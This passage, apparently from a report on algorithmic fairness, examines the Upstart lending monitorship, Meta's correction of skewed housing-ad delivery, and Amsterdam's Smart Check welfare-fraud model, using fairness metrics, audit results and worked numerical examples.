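| B | 0.795 | 0.6% | 59% | 50% | 0.85 |
| C | 0.776 | 3.0% | 58% | 54% | 0.93 |

A lender that accepts no loss of AUC keeps model A. If it accepted a loss of up to 1 percent, it would choose B, and if it accepted up to 5 percent, it would choose C. The search produces the same three models in each case, so whether anything changes for applicants depends on the limit the lender sets.

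### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart runs a lending platform whose machine-learning model helps banks and investors decide whom to lend to and at what interest rate. The model uses information about applicants' education. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024) describes a dispute over the use of this information. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that applicants from historically Black colleges and Hispanic-serving institutions paid more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed the findings but stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores.

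In December 2020, Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights organisation, agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Under the agreement (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020), the firm would test Upstart's model for adverse impact and look for less discriminatory alternatives that maintained its "predictiveness". The parties later disagreed about what that required. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, had separately required Upstart to research alternative models.

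Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), the third of four reports, explains the tests. The monitor estimated applicants' race and looked for less discriminatory models if a group's impact ratio for approvals was significantly below 1 and below 0.90, a stricter limit than the four-fifths rule. For interest rates, it divided the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation and set a limit of 0.30. If Black borrowers paid 22 percent on average and white borrowers 20 percent, with a standard deviation of 8 points, the result would be 0.25, within the limit.

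Black applicants' approval ratio was below 0.90 in each of the three quarters tested in 2021 and early 2022. No other group's ratio fell below 0.90, and the gaps in interest rates were within the limit. The public reports omit the exact ratios, which are treated as confidential.

Relman Colfax did not adjust the approval gap for creditworthiness, because even a legitimate measure of credit risk might have a less discriminatory substitute. The gap therefore does not show that Upstart held Black applicants to a stricter standard. Other measures can show a disparity in the opposite direction. *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (2025) examined about 80,000 personal loans from a large US online lending platform. Loans to Black borrowers and to men earned less profit than loans to other groups, which suggests that the platform offered these borrowers relatively favourable terms.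 The study traced the difference to risk predictions that were miscalibrated by race and sex.

### The alternatives that the monitor found

The monitor used an optimisation program to search for combinations of inputs and training settings that reduced the disparity. It ruled out models that created significant new gaps for other groups or significantly worsened existing ones. Two alternatives stood out:

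| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Change in number of applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in lenders' and investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The error score combined mistakes about default with mistakes about early repayment, which also reduces a lender's income. Both models improved the approval ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants, but Relman Colfax reported that only Model 4 raised every group's ratio to at least 0.90.

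Upstart would have earned more in fees from either model, while its partners would have borne the expected loss. The profit estimates are uncertain because they depend on the existing model's predictions being correct. In a check on loans from 2017 and early 2018, all three models predicted too many defaults, so the additional borrowers might have been more profitable than estimated. When the monitor considered only defaults, Model 2 identified them as well as the existing model did.

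Relman Colfax concluded that it would probably have recommended Model 2. But Upstart had updated its own model before the analysis was finished, so it never used the alternative.

### How much accuracy to give up

The monitor's limit came from cross-validation, in which developers divide the data into equal parts, or folds, and test the model on each fold after training it on the others. With five folds, the average error had a standard error of 10 points. The monitor reasoned that Upstart had already accepted this much chance variation when it adopted the model, so an alternative whose error was no more than 10 points higher should serve the business about as well.

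Upstart instead compared the two models' errors on the same folds. An invented example shows why this can give a different answer:

| Fold | Current model's error | Alternative's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 970 | 975 | 5 |
| 2 | 985 | 989 | 4 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 5 |
| 4 | 1,015 | 1,021 | 6 |
| 5 | 1,030 | 1,035 | 5 |

The current model's average error is 1,000, with a standard error of about 11, so the monitor would accept an alternative that averages 1,005. But the alternative is worse on every fold, by an average of 5 points with a standard error of only 0.3, so Upstart would reject it.

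Upstart's comparison is the better test of which model is more accurate, because some folds are harder than others for both models to predict. But neither Upstart's comparison nor the monitor's method directly measures whether a 5-point difference matters to the business. Relman Colfax calculated that its limit would shrink to about 5 points with 15 folds, although a 5-point error would cost the same. A limit based on expected losses would avoid this problem but would need reliable profit estimates.

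To test whether small differences last, the monitor trained two simplified models on loans made before December 2018. The less discriminatory model performed 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This supports the monitor's view that a performance gap measured in development may largely disappear in use. The evidence is limited, though, because the monitor had chosen which inputs to remove using data that included the later loans.

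By the end of the monitorship in 2024, Upstart had adopted most of the recommendations, including the 0.90 limit and a disparity test before every model update. It rejected the rule on acceptable accuracy loss, arguing that its business depended on the most accurate predictions possible and that investors were very sensitive to errors. Relman Colfax replied that developers tune the original model to score well on the chosen measure, so an alternative will often score slightly worse. A lender that requires equal performance may rarely adopt one, and its tests risk becoming "window-dressing". Upstart said its stricter rule could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this. The monitorship therefore produced no comparison of approval gaps before and after a less discriminatory model went into use.

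### Testing whether an improvement exists

A court or regulator may need to know whether a lender could have reduced a disparity without losing accuracy. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, developed a statistical test for this. They call a model fairness-improvable if another permitted model is at least as accurate for each group and has a smaller gap between groups. "Accuracy" can mean any business objective, including profit, and the analyst can require the gap to shrink by a chosen factor. The test starts from the assumption that no such model exists and has four steps:

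1. Randomly split the data into a training set and a test set.
2. Use the training set to find a promising alternative, by any search method.
3. Compare it with the current model on the test set. To estimate how much the results could vary by chance, draw many new samples from the test set, allowing the same person to appear more than once. This is called bootstrapping.
4. Repeat the process with new splits and take the median p-value. Conclude that an improvement exists only if the median is below half the usual significance level.

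Suppose five splits give p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.018, 0.040 and 0.210. The median, 0.018, is below the limit of 0.025 for a test at the 5 percent level, so the analyst would conclude that the current model can be improved. Using the median prevents a lender or its critic from reporting only the most convenient split.

Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to the hospital risk score that had predicted cost instead of illness. They found that the hospital could have greatly reduced the gap between groups without losing accuracy. In credit, the test would not resolve the Upstart dispute, because it doesn't determine how much loss of accuracy is acceptable. A negative result also would not rule out a better model, since the search might have missed it or the test set might have been too small.

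### Why a fairer model may not stay fairer

When a lender tests thousands of models, some are likely to look fair by luck. If 1,000 models all have a true impact ratio of 0.80, and their measurement errors are random and independent with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best-looking model will have a measured ratio of about 0.90 on average. On new applicants, its ratio would return to about 0.80. The effect is smaller in a real search because the lender tests similar models on the same people. Auerbach and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing the model on one set of people and testing it on another.

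A separate test set does not protect against a change in who applies. Suppose the invented model B approves 70 percent of Black applicants with a degree and 40 percent of those without. If a third have a degree, it approves 50 percent overall. If new advertising reduces the share with a degree to a sixth, the approval rate falls to 45 percent. With white approvals still at 59 percent, the impact ratio drops from 0.85 to 0.76, even though the model has not changed. Pymetrics's hiring models may have had the same weakness.

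The Upstart monitor's test on later loans did not answer this question because it reported only the models' accuracy, not their approval gaps. It also covered only people who had received loans, so neither the old model nor its replacement can detect past mistakes about rejected applicants.

### What lenders do in practice

Upstart was unusual in opening its model to outsiders. To learn what other firms do, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) contacted more than 100 people, partly through their own networks, and interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors from dozens of organisations for *The Fair Lending Model*. The interviews lasted up to an hour and covered testing methods, legal advice and internal disagreements. The researchers then grouped the answers by theme.

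Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a dedicated fair-lending team. These teams typically check whether a model's inputs stand in for race or sex, then test the riskiest models for disparate impact. Many lenders estimate applicants' race from surnames and addresses.

Most participants said their main way of reducing a disparity was drop-one analysis, which removes one input at a time and retrains the model. With 20 inputs, this tests only 20 of the more than a million possible combinations. Removing one input may also change little if others carry the same information. A few firms trained thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest one whose performance was within 1 or 2 percent of the best.

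Other firms allowed no loss of accuracy. One participant reported that modellers treated a change of 0.000001 in AUC as meaningful. Two said their firms let models deteriorate by more than that in ordinary use before retraining them. Relman Colfax had similarly noted that some lenders accept a decline of up to 5 percent on a common accuracy measure. A firm that accepts such a decline for convenience has a weak case for refusing a smaller one to reduce a disparity.

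Lenders' internal organisation also hinders the search. Many lenders do not let model builders see race data, or even the results of the disparity tests. One engineer described being told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. Business executives usually make the final decision and can reject an alternative model as too expensive.

Participants said regulators' examinations drove this work more than the threat of lawsuits did. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". But lawsuits can matter too. *Enforcing Fair Lending* (Maury, Suher and Zhang, 2026) studied US fair-lending cases from 1991 to 2023 and found that mortgage lenders rejected fewer Black applicants after settling claims of discrimination against Black borrowers.

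The interviews did not include small lenders or state regulators, and participants may have made their firms' practices sound better than they were. Black and colleagues had no data on approval gaps, so they could not measure how much any of these methods helped.

### The duty to search and the use of race data

In a disparate-impact lawsuit, the claimant must normally show that a less discriminatory alternative exists, but Kim and Eisler noted that claimants often lack the necessary data. In a paper summarised in Upturn's *Across the Field*, Black, Koepke and others propose instead that companies using algorithms in housing, employment and credit should have a duty to search for and adopt less discriminatory models.

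Such a duty would still need a rule on how much loss is acceptable. Under federal commentary on credit discrimination, the test used to be whether a lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less disparate means. Some courts require an "equally effective" alternative, which favours Upstart's position, although others have said that the alternative need not be identical in effectiveness. Relman Colfax found no case that directly addressed the kind of testing it had done.

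Another dispute is about using race data to develop a model that does not use race to make decisions. Many lenders believe that this risks disparate treatment. Some allow staff to compare group gaps only after training, when choosing between finished models. Using race during training can make the search more effective, but fewer lenders accept methods that do this. Black and colleagues disagree with the lenders' cautious reading of the law, and several participants thought complex models required newer methods.

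The opposing argument is that choosing a model for its racial results is itself a decision based on race. The Mortgage Bankers Association made a related argument when it sued to block New Jersey's disparate-impact rule, saying the rule pushed lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A lender can answer that the chosen model applies the same criteria to everyone, but this may not satisfy a court that objects to the reason for choosing it.

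### US fair-lending rules in 2026

Federal policy has moved away from requiring these searches. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed disparate impact from federal credit regulations and changed the provisions on discouraging applicants and on special-purpose credit programmes. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) explains that the bureau now interprets the Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics as not covering the effects of a neutral practice. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the Act as covering those effects, and the rule does not change the statute.

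The rule also restricts special-purpose credit programmes, which let lenders offer better terms to disadvantaged groups. Upstart had proposed using one to lower some borrowers' interest rates, but the monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse the proposal. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, the rule makes it practically impossible for any for-profit lender to run such a programme.

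Supervision had changed before the rule took effect. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 it no longer used disparate impact in examinations or enforcement. According to Cooley, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, removed references to disparate impact from its guidance and deferred upcoming fair-lending examinations. If lenders searched for alternatives mainly because of examinations, many may now search less.

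Lenders still have some reason to continue. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises them to keep doing disparate-impact analysis, because the Fair Housing Act and many state laws still apply. The federal rule could also change again. One lawsuit in the District of Columbia seeks to overturn it. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community-development association filed another on 29 October, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers' announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

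## Meta's correction of skewed ad delivery

Many jobs and flats are now advertised on social media, and people can't apply for those they never hear about. In 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began correcting the delivery of US housing ads so that the people who saw an ad would better match, by race and sex, the audience the advertiser had chosen. Outsiders can run some ads with and without this correction, which made it possible to compare corrected and uncorrected results in a live system. The pymetrics and Upstart cases lacked such a comparison.

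### How a neutrally targeted ad reaches mostly one group

An advertiser sets a budget and describes an audience, such as adults in a particular city. Whenever one of those adults is about to see an ad on Facebook, the ads aimed at that person compete in an auction. As Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, each ad has a total value:

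total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

Meta's software usually sets the bid for the advertiser. The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad.

Suppose a job ad has a bid of $2 and a quality score of 0.02, and Meta predicts a 4 percent chance that a certain man will click and a 3 percent chance that a certain woman will. The ad's total value is 0.10 for him and 0.08 for her. If the best competing ad is worth 0.09 for both of them, he sees the job ad and she doesn't, even though the predictions differ by only one percentage point and the advertiser wanted to reach them both.

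*Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) describes two causes of skew besides predicted relevance. Some groups cost more to reach because more advertisers compete for them. In one study, ads for careers in science and technology reached more men than women for this reason, although the advertiser had intended them to be neutral. Groups can also differ in how often they actually respond to an ad, in which case even perfectly accurate predictions would produce a skewed audience.

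### Audits with paired ads

An ad's audience can be skewed for reasons other than the platform's software. Men may have been online more that day, for example, or cheaper to reach. In 2019, Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues controlled for such causes by targeting two ads at the same audience at the same time. Market prices and patterns of use affect both ads equally, so a difference in who sees them must come from how the platform responds to the ads themselves. If an ad for one job reaches 70 percent men and an ad for another reaches 45 percent, the 25-point gap shows that the platform treated the ads differently, which neither figure could show alone.

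*Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) reviews earlier audits of ad delivery. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues showed that Facebook delivered job and housing ads unevenly by sex and race even when the advertiser targeted all groups equally. In 2021, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann found that differences in qualifications could not explain the skew in job ads. In a later audit of education ads, they found that ads for predatory colleges went more often to Black users than to white users.

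Meta tells advertisers the sex, age and region of the people who saw an ad, but not their race. Auditors infer viewers' race using voter records from states such as North Carolina, which list each voter's race. They upload a list of only Black voters from some regions and only white voters from others, so that a viewer's region reveals the viewer's race.

Few states publish such records, so auditors elsewhere have to infer race, and errors in the inference make skew look smaller than it is. Suppose one ad reaches an audience that is 60 percent Black, the ad paired with it reaches one that is 40 percent Black, and the auditor mislabels a fifth of the Black people and a fifth of everyone else. The first audience will appear to be 56 percent Black (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40) and the second 44 percent, so a true gap of 20 points will look like 12. In a small test, chance could easily explain a gap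 of that size. An auditor who knows the error rates can reverse the calculation, and the correction that Imana, Korolova and Heidemann propose is based on this idea.

### The 2022 settlement

The Justice Department sued Meta on 21 June 2022 for violating the Fair Housing Act. According to the department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the complaint alleged that the algorithms choosing who saw housing ads relied partly on characteristics the Act protects. The court approved a settlement six days later. Meta denied wrongdoing but paid $115,054, then the maximum civil penalty under the Act. It also stopped using a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

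The system compares two sets of percentages. The first describes the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. A group's eligible ratio is its share of all the ad impressions that this audience received in those 30 days, where an impression is one showing of one ad. Heavy users therefore count for more than occasional ones. The second set describes the ad itself, and a group's delivery ratio is its share of that ad's impressions. The settlement's "variance", which differs from the statistician's measure of the same name, is half the sum of the gaps between them:

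variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Meta calculates it separately for sex, which users state in their profiles, and for race, which it estimates with BISG. An invented housing ad might have these figures:

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible ratio | 60% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Delivery ratio | 50% | 27% | 14% | 9% |
| Gap | 10 points | 12 points | 1 point | 1 point |

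The gaps add up to 24 points, and the variance is half that, or 12 percent. To match the eligible audience, Meta would have to move 12 percent of the ad's impressions from Black users to the other groups.

This is close to statistical parity, applied only to the people the advertiser chose. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues at Meta, who describe the system in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), suggest that it also amounts to equal opportunity if everyone who fits the targeting counts as qualified to see the ad. The measure takes the targeting as given, so a landlord who advertises only in a mostly white town can have a variance of zero.

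### How the system changes bids

The system adjusts the bid. In the job ad example, the ad's total value for the woman was 0.08, and the competing ad's was 0.09. If the system multiplies the bid by 1.25, the job ad's total value rises to $2.50 × 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.095, and she sees the job ad.

A model trained by reinforcement learning decides when to raise a bid. For each possible viewer, it receives a list of numbers that summarises that person, but not their race or sex. It also receives the direction of the ad's latest variance for each group, such as "too few women so far". During training, it earned a point for each impression that went to an underserved group and lost one for each that went to an overserved group. If an ad had reached too few women, a further 40 impressions to women and 30 to men would earn 10 points. The model can therefore learn which kinds of user tend to belong to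 each group without individual labels. Meta trained separate models for sex and race and combines their decisions by a fixed rule.

To protect privacy, Meta adds random noise to the count of impressions for each group and updates the variance only after a certain number of impressions. It has not published that number or the amount of noise. Advertisers never learn how the system changed their bids.

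Timmaraju and colleagues reported that the system significantly improved results on Meta's fairness measure in live tests and that the company had deployed it for all US users who see housing ads. Meta extended it to employment and credit ads later in 2023, although the settlement did not require this.

### Coverage targets and the outside reviewer

The settlement sets targets for coverage, the share of housing ads whose variance is no more than 5 or 10 percent, so some ads may exceed these limits. The targets rose in three steps during 2023. For example, the target for race at the 10 percent limit rose from 72.2 percent in April to 81.0 percent in December for ads with more than 1,000 impressions.

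Every four months Meta reported its results to the consulting firm Guidehouse, which Meta had proposed and paid and the Justice Department had approved. The table gives the final targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, the results for late 2023 from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), published in March, and those for mid-2024 from Guidehouse's October report of the same title:

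| Measure | Target | September–December 2023 | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Race, variance up to 10% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Race, variance up to 5% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

Meta also met the slightly lower targets for ads with at least 300 impressions. These figures show that Meta complied, but not how much difference the system made, because they include no coverage rate for ads delivered without it.

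Guidehouse recalculated the variance of each ad from totals that Meta supplied, and its coverage figures matched Meta's exactly. It had no data on individual users, so it could not check whether the totals were right and instead tested Meta's procedures on an artificial dataset of 10 million users and 10,000 ads. This work led Meta to discover that in late 2023 its software had often drawn smaller samples of the eligible audience than it was supposed to. Guidehouse concluded that the error was too small to affect compliance.

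The results also depend on choices about missing and estimated data. Meta leaves people of unknown sex out of the calculation for sex, and people whose race it cannot estimate out of the calculation for race. When Guidehouse counted every ad seriously affected by such gaps or by small samples as a failure in the October report, coverage for race at the 10 percent limit fell from 83.8 to 83.0 percent among ads with at least 300 impressions, still above the target of 80.1 percent. In the artificial data, raising the certainty required for Meta to use a BISG estimate from 50 to 60 percent changed a similar coverage figure by about 2 points.

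Guidehouse ran no ads of its own and received no information about what the correction cost advertisers.

### An independent test

Imana, Shen and colleagues tested the correction from outside Meta by running the same ad twice, once with the correction and once without. They could not do this with a real housing ad, because Meta may reject it if the advertiser does not declare it as housing. But Meta accepts other ads declared as housing, and the researchers inferred from public statements that this declaration turns the correction on.

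The researchers used six ads, one for a hair product associated with Black women, one for golf, two for universities, one for insurance and one for a financial product. Each version had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours. Its audience was a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. They ran each comparison on three different lists, once to measure race and once to measure sex, which gave 36 pairs.

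The correction reduced the variance for race from above 10 percent to below 10 percent in all 18 pairs, and to below 5 percent in 15 of them. The variance for sex needed less correction, since it was already below 5 percent in 15 of the 18 uncorrected ads.

On average, the corrected ads reached 9.82 percent fewer people for the same money, and the cost per person reached rose by 12.02 percent. One likely reason is that the system raises bids for people whom Meta considers less likely to click, and the advertiser pays for those bids.

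Meta's voluntary extension of the correction to employment and credit ads worked much less well. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair-product ad as housing, 43 to 44 percent of its impressions went to Black users. When they declared it as employment or credit, the share was 55 to 60 percent, close to the 60 to 65 percent without any label, and the variance stayed above the 10 percent limit for housing ads. They tested only one ad, shown to three audiences, but the result is a reason to doubt that Meta applied the same standard to jobs and loans as to housing.

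The eligible ratio, which only Meta knows, is the least certain number in the test. Imana and colleagues estimated it by averaging the delivery ratios of all the corrected ads, which gave 42 percent for Black users and 58 percent for white users. This is partly circular, because they assumed that the system meets its target and then compared the corrected ads with their own average. However, the makeup of the matched audience supports the estimate. Meta could match only some of the uploaded voters to accounts, and those it matched were about 43 percent Black and 57 percent white.

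Two features of the design could also have affected the results. The two versions of an ad went to different lists of voters to keep the versions from bidding against each other, and one list may have attracted more competition from other advertisers. The researchers also inferred race from region but did not repeat the test with the regions swapped, which would have doubled the cost. A difference between regions could therefore look like a difference between races, although an earlier audit that swapped the regions got similar results. The ads were small and ran in one state, and none of them offered housing.

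### What the settlement's measure leaves out

The settlement counts impressions instead of people. Imana and colleagues give the example of a housing ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times. If the eligible audience is half male and half female, the variance is zero, even though the ad reached 100 men and only one woman. Counting the people reached in each group would avoid this problem.

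Coverage also gives every ad above the minimum size the same weight. An ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million, so Meta could meet its targets by correcting small ads and leaving the largest uncorrected. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using nearly 33,000 political ads from 2024, which had received 1.3 billion impressions in total. The 81 percent target for race allows 19 percent of ads to miss the limit. If those were the largest ads, they would account for 78.9 percent of the sample's impressions.

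There is no evidence that Meta chose ads in this way, and housing ads may vary less in size than political ones. In Guidehouse's October report, coverage was slightly higher for ads with more than 1,000 impressions than for all ads with at least 300, whereas neglecting larger ads would have made it lower. But that comparison doesn't show whether coverage was lower for ads with a million impressions. Imana and colleagues recommend setting separate targets for ads of different sizes.

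The third weakness is that the targets permit levelling down. Suppose the eligible audience is half Black and half white, and an uncorrected ad reaches 600 Black and 400 white people, once each. Its variance is 10 percent. A correction that reached 390 people from each group would bring the variance to zero, but fewer people in both groups would see the ad. Simulations by Joachim Baumann and colleagues had already suggested that corrections to ad delivery carry this risk unless a rule prevents the total number of impressions from falling. Baumann's thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), also reports cases outside advertising in which constraints meant to increase fairness made some subgroups significantly worse off.

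Imana and colleagues found a similar effect in practice when they compared corrected and uncorrected versions of the hair-product ad in six pairs, three by race and three by sex. In four pairs, the correction reduced the number of people reached in both groups. In a fifth, one group's number fell sharply and the other's did not rise enough to offset the drop. If the same happened with a housing ad, fewer people of any group would learn about the home.

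### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tested a simpler correction. They divided the $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 ad that used Meta's system. Across 36 comparisons, the split campaigns nearly always reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person. Correcting skew therefore doesn't require the higher cost of Meta's system.

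The comparison doesn't show that splitting would satisfy the settlement. Equal budgets don't necessarily buy equal numbers of impressions, and the published results compare reach and cost but not variance. Housing advertisers also could not split their ads themselves, because the settlement bars Meta from offering them targeting by protected characteristics. The researchers could do so only because their voter lists recorded race and sex.

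They suggest that Meta could split budgets on advertisers' behalf, using the estimates of race it already makes. This would be easier to explain than a learned bid multiplier. But Meta would have to sort individual users by estimated race and spend a fixed sum on each group, which could raise the same legal objection as separate thresholds. Meta's present system does not give the bidding model anyone's race.

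Splitting also misses people whose group the platform doesn't know. Corpus and Koenecke ran into this problem while working with a US state agency that advertised support for small businesses on Google Search. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, partly because women owned only 39 percent of US businesses in 2023. Between April and November 2024, Google had consistently shown the agency's ads more often to users it labelled male.

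Google lets advertisers target users it has labelled male or female, but not those it has labelled "unknown". Separate campaigns for men and women would therefore have excluded users labelled "unknown". This group can be large because many people search without logging in. It is probably not a random sample, because people who leave little trace online tend to be poorer, and some users without a label are non-binary.

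In early 2025 Corpus and Koenecke ran a version of budget splitting that targeted the two labelled groups while keeping unknown users in the audience. It reduced the skew, though not as much as targeting every user by gender would, and it cost less. The result depends on Google's labels, which are partly guesses based on browsing behaviour.

### The settlement's scheduled end

When the targets took effect in January 2023, the Justice Department announced that court oversight of Meta would last until 27 June 2026. In a paper for a conference held the week oversight was due to end, Corpus and Koenecke still described the system as operating. The scheduled end date does not show whether Meta has since kept, changed or withdrawn the system. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by Guidehouse, the latest covering the summer of 2024.

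If the settlement ended on schedule, Meta no longer has to meet coverage targets or submit to outside review, although the Fair Housing Act still applies to housing ads. Any correction would then be voluntary, like the one for employment and credit ads, which had changed the hair-product ad's audience only slightly.

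## Amsterdam's trial of a corrected welfare-fraud model

In 2023 the city of Amsterdam tried Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for staff to investigate. An early version had wrongly flagged too many people with foreign nationalities. The city corrected it by reweighing the training data, and in a test the gap by nationality almost disappeared. When the city used the corrected model on new applicants, gaps appeared in the opposite direction.

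The city began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year the public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Amsterdam wanted to avoid such a scandal by consulting experts, testing for bias and publishing how the model worked. It hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of faulty applications. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the city also wanted to keep applicants out of debt, because people who receive too much have to pay it back.

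### How Smart Check scored applications

Normally a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. Smart Check was meant to take over this first screening. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, an enforcement officer would check each flagged application before a colleague investigated it fully, and a third employee would make the decision. A wrong flag therefore did not always lead to a full investigation.

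The model was an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate contribution for each feature, or piece of information about the applicant, and adds the contributions up. Suppose the total starts at −0.2. The model adds 0.5 for an earlier benefit claim, subtracts 0.1 for the applicant's assets and adds 0.3 for the number of addresses on file. The total, t, is 0.5, and the score is 1/(1 + e^−t), or 0.62. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56, so it would flag this one. Without the 0.3 for addresses, the score would be 0.55 and the application would not be flagged. Staff could see which facts produced a flag, which is difficult with most machine-learning models.

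Smart Check used 15 features, including the three in this example. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) had warned that bias often arises when a model uses sensitive information such as age or gender. Leaving out such information did not prevent bias in Smart Check.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations to predict whether staff had considered a case "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs a University of Amsterdam lab the city consulted, warned that such labels could carry over caseworkers' past mistakes about particular ethnic groups.

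### Four measures of the first model's errors

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by a non-profit newsroom that later audited Smart Check, gives these figures for the original model:

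| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model flagged about 346 out of 1,000 Dutch applicants, 137 of them wrongly, and 530 out of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, 177 of them wrongly. Non-Dutch applicants were worse off on every measure except the false discovery rate (the share of flags that were wrong), which was higher for Dutch applicants.

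The figures imply that 47 percent of Dutch applicants and 60 percent of non-Dutch applicants were worth investigating. Because of this difference in base rates, the model could flag non-Dutch applicants more often, and a larger share of those flags could still be correct. COMPAS had produced the same pattern with Black and white defendants. Lighthouse Reports does not say which dataset the figures come from, but base rates this high are closer to those in the training data than to those among ordinary applications.

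The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

### Why the city counted wrongly flagged people

The city decided to equalise the share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. An investigation can be stressful and delay a payment the applicant needs, so the city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the efficiency of the model's predictions and not enough on the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

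The false positive share is also easier to measure than the false positive rate, because it requires only the size of each group and the number of wrong flags. The false positive rate also requires the number of unflagged applications that were sound. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study of Dutch public-sector algorithms, Weerts (2026) notes that in fraud detection, officials usually know the true outcome only for people they have checked. For applications that Smart Check did not flag, the city relied on caseworkers' judgement.

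But equal false positive shares can be unfair to honest applicants. Suppose the model wrongly flags 140 out of 1,000 people in each group, and the base rates are 47 percent for Dutch applicants and 60 percent for non-Dutch applicants. Those 140 come from 530 honest Dutch applicants but only 400 honest non-Dutch applicants, so an honest applicant's risk of being wrongly flagged (the false positive rate) is 26 percent in the Dutch group and 35 percent in the non-Dutch group.

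### The correction and its effect on parents

The city used reweighing to correct the model. Among investigation-worthy cases in the training data, it gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western nationality. It did the reverse among the other cases. This weakened the association between features common among non-Western applicants and faulty applications in the data used to retrain the model.

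In the test, the retrained model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. In the city's internal tests, it was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed scrutiny. The city claimed in its register entry that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did for almost all sensitive characteristics.

The city had corrected only for nationality, and the gap between men and women remained. The model had also been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and reweighing widened that gap. The city had not checked for bias against parents, so nobody found the problem until the journalists audited the model.

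Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned of such side effects. He argued that reweighing by nationality could leave the model biased against women with a migration background, and that correcting for that could leave it biased against such women in particular postcodes.

### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, the corrected model screened nearly 1,600 new applications, and its flags could now lead to investigations. The model was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

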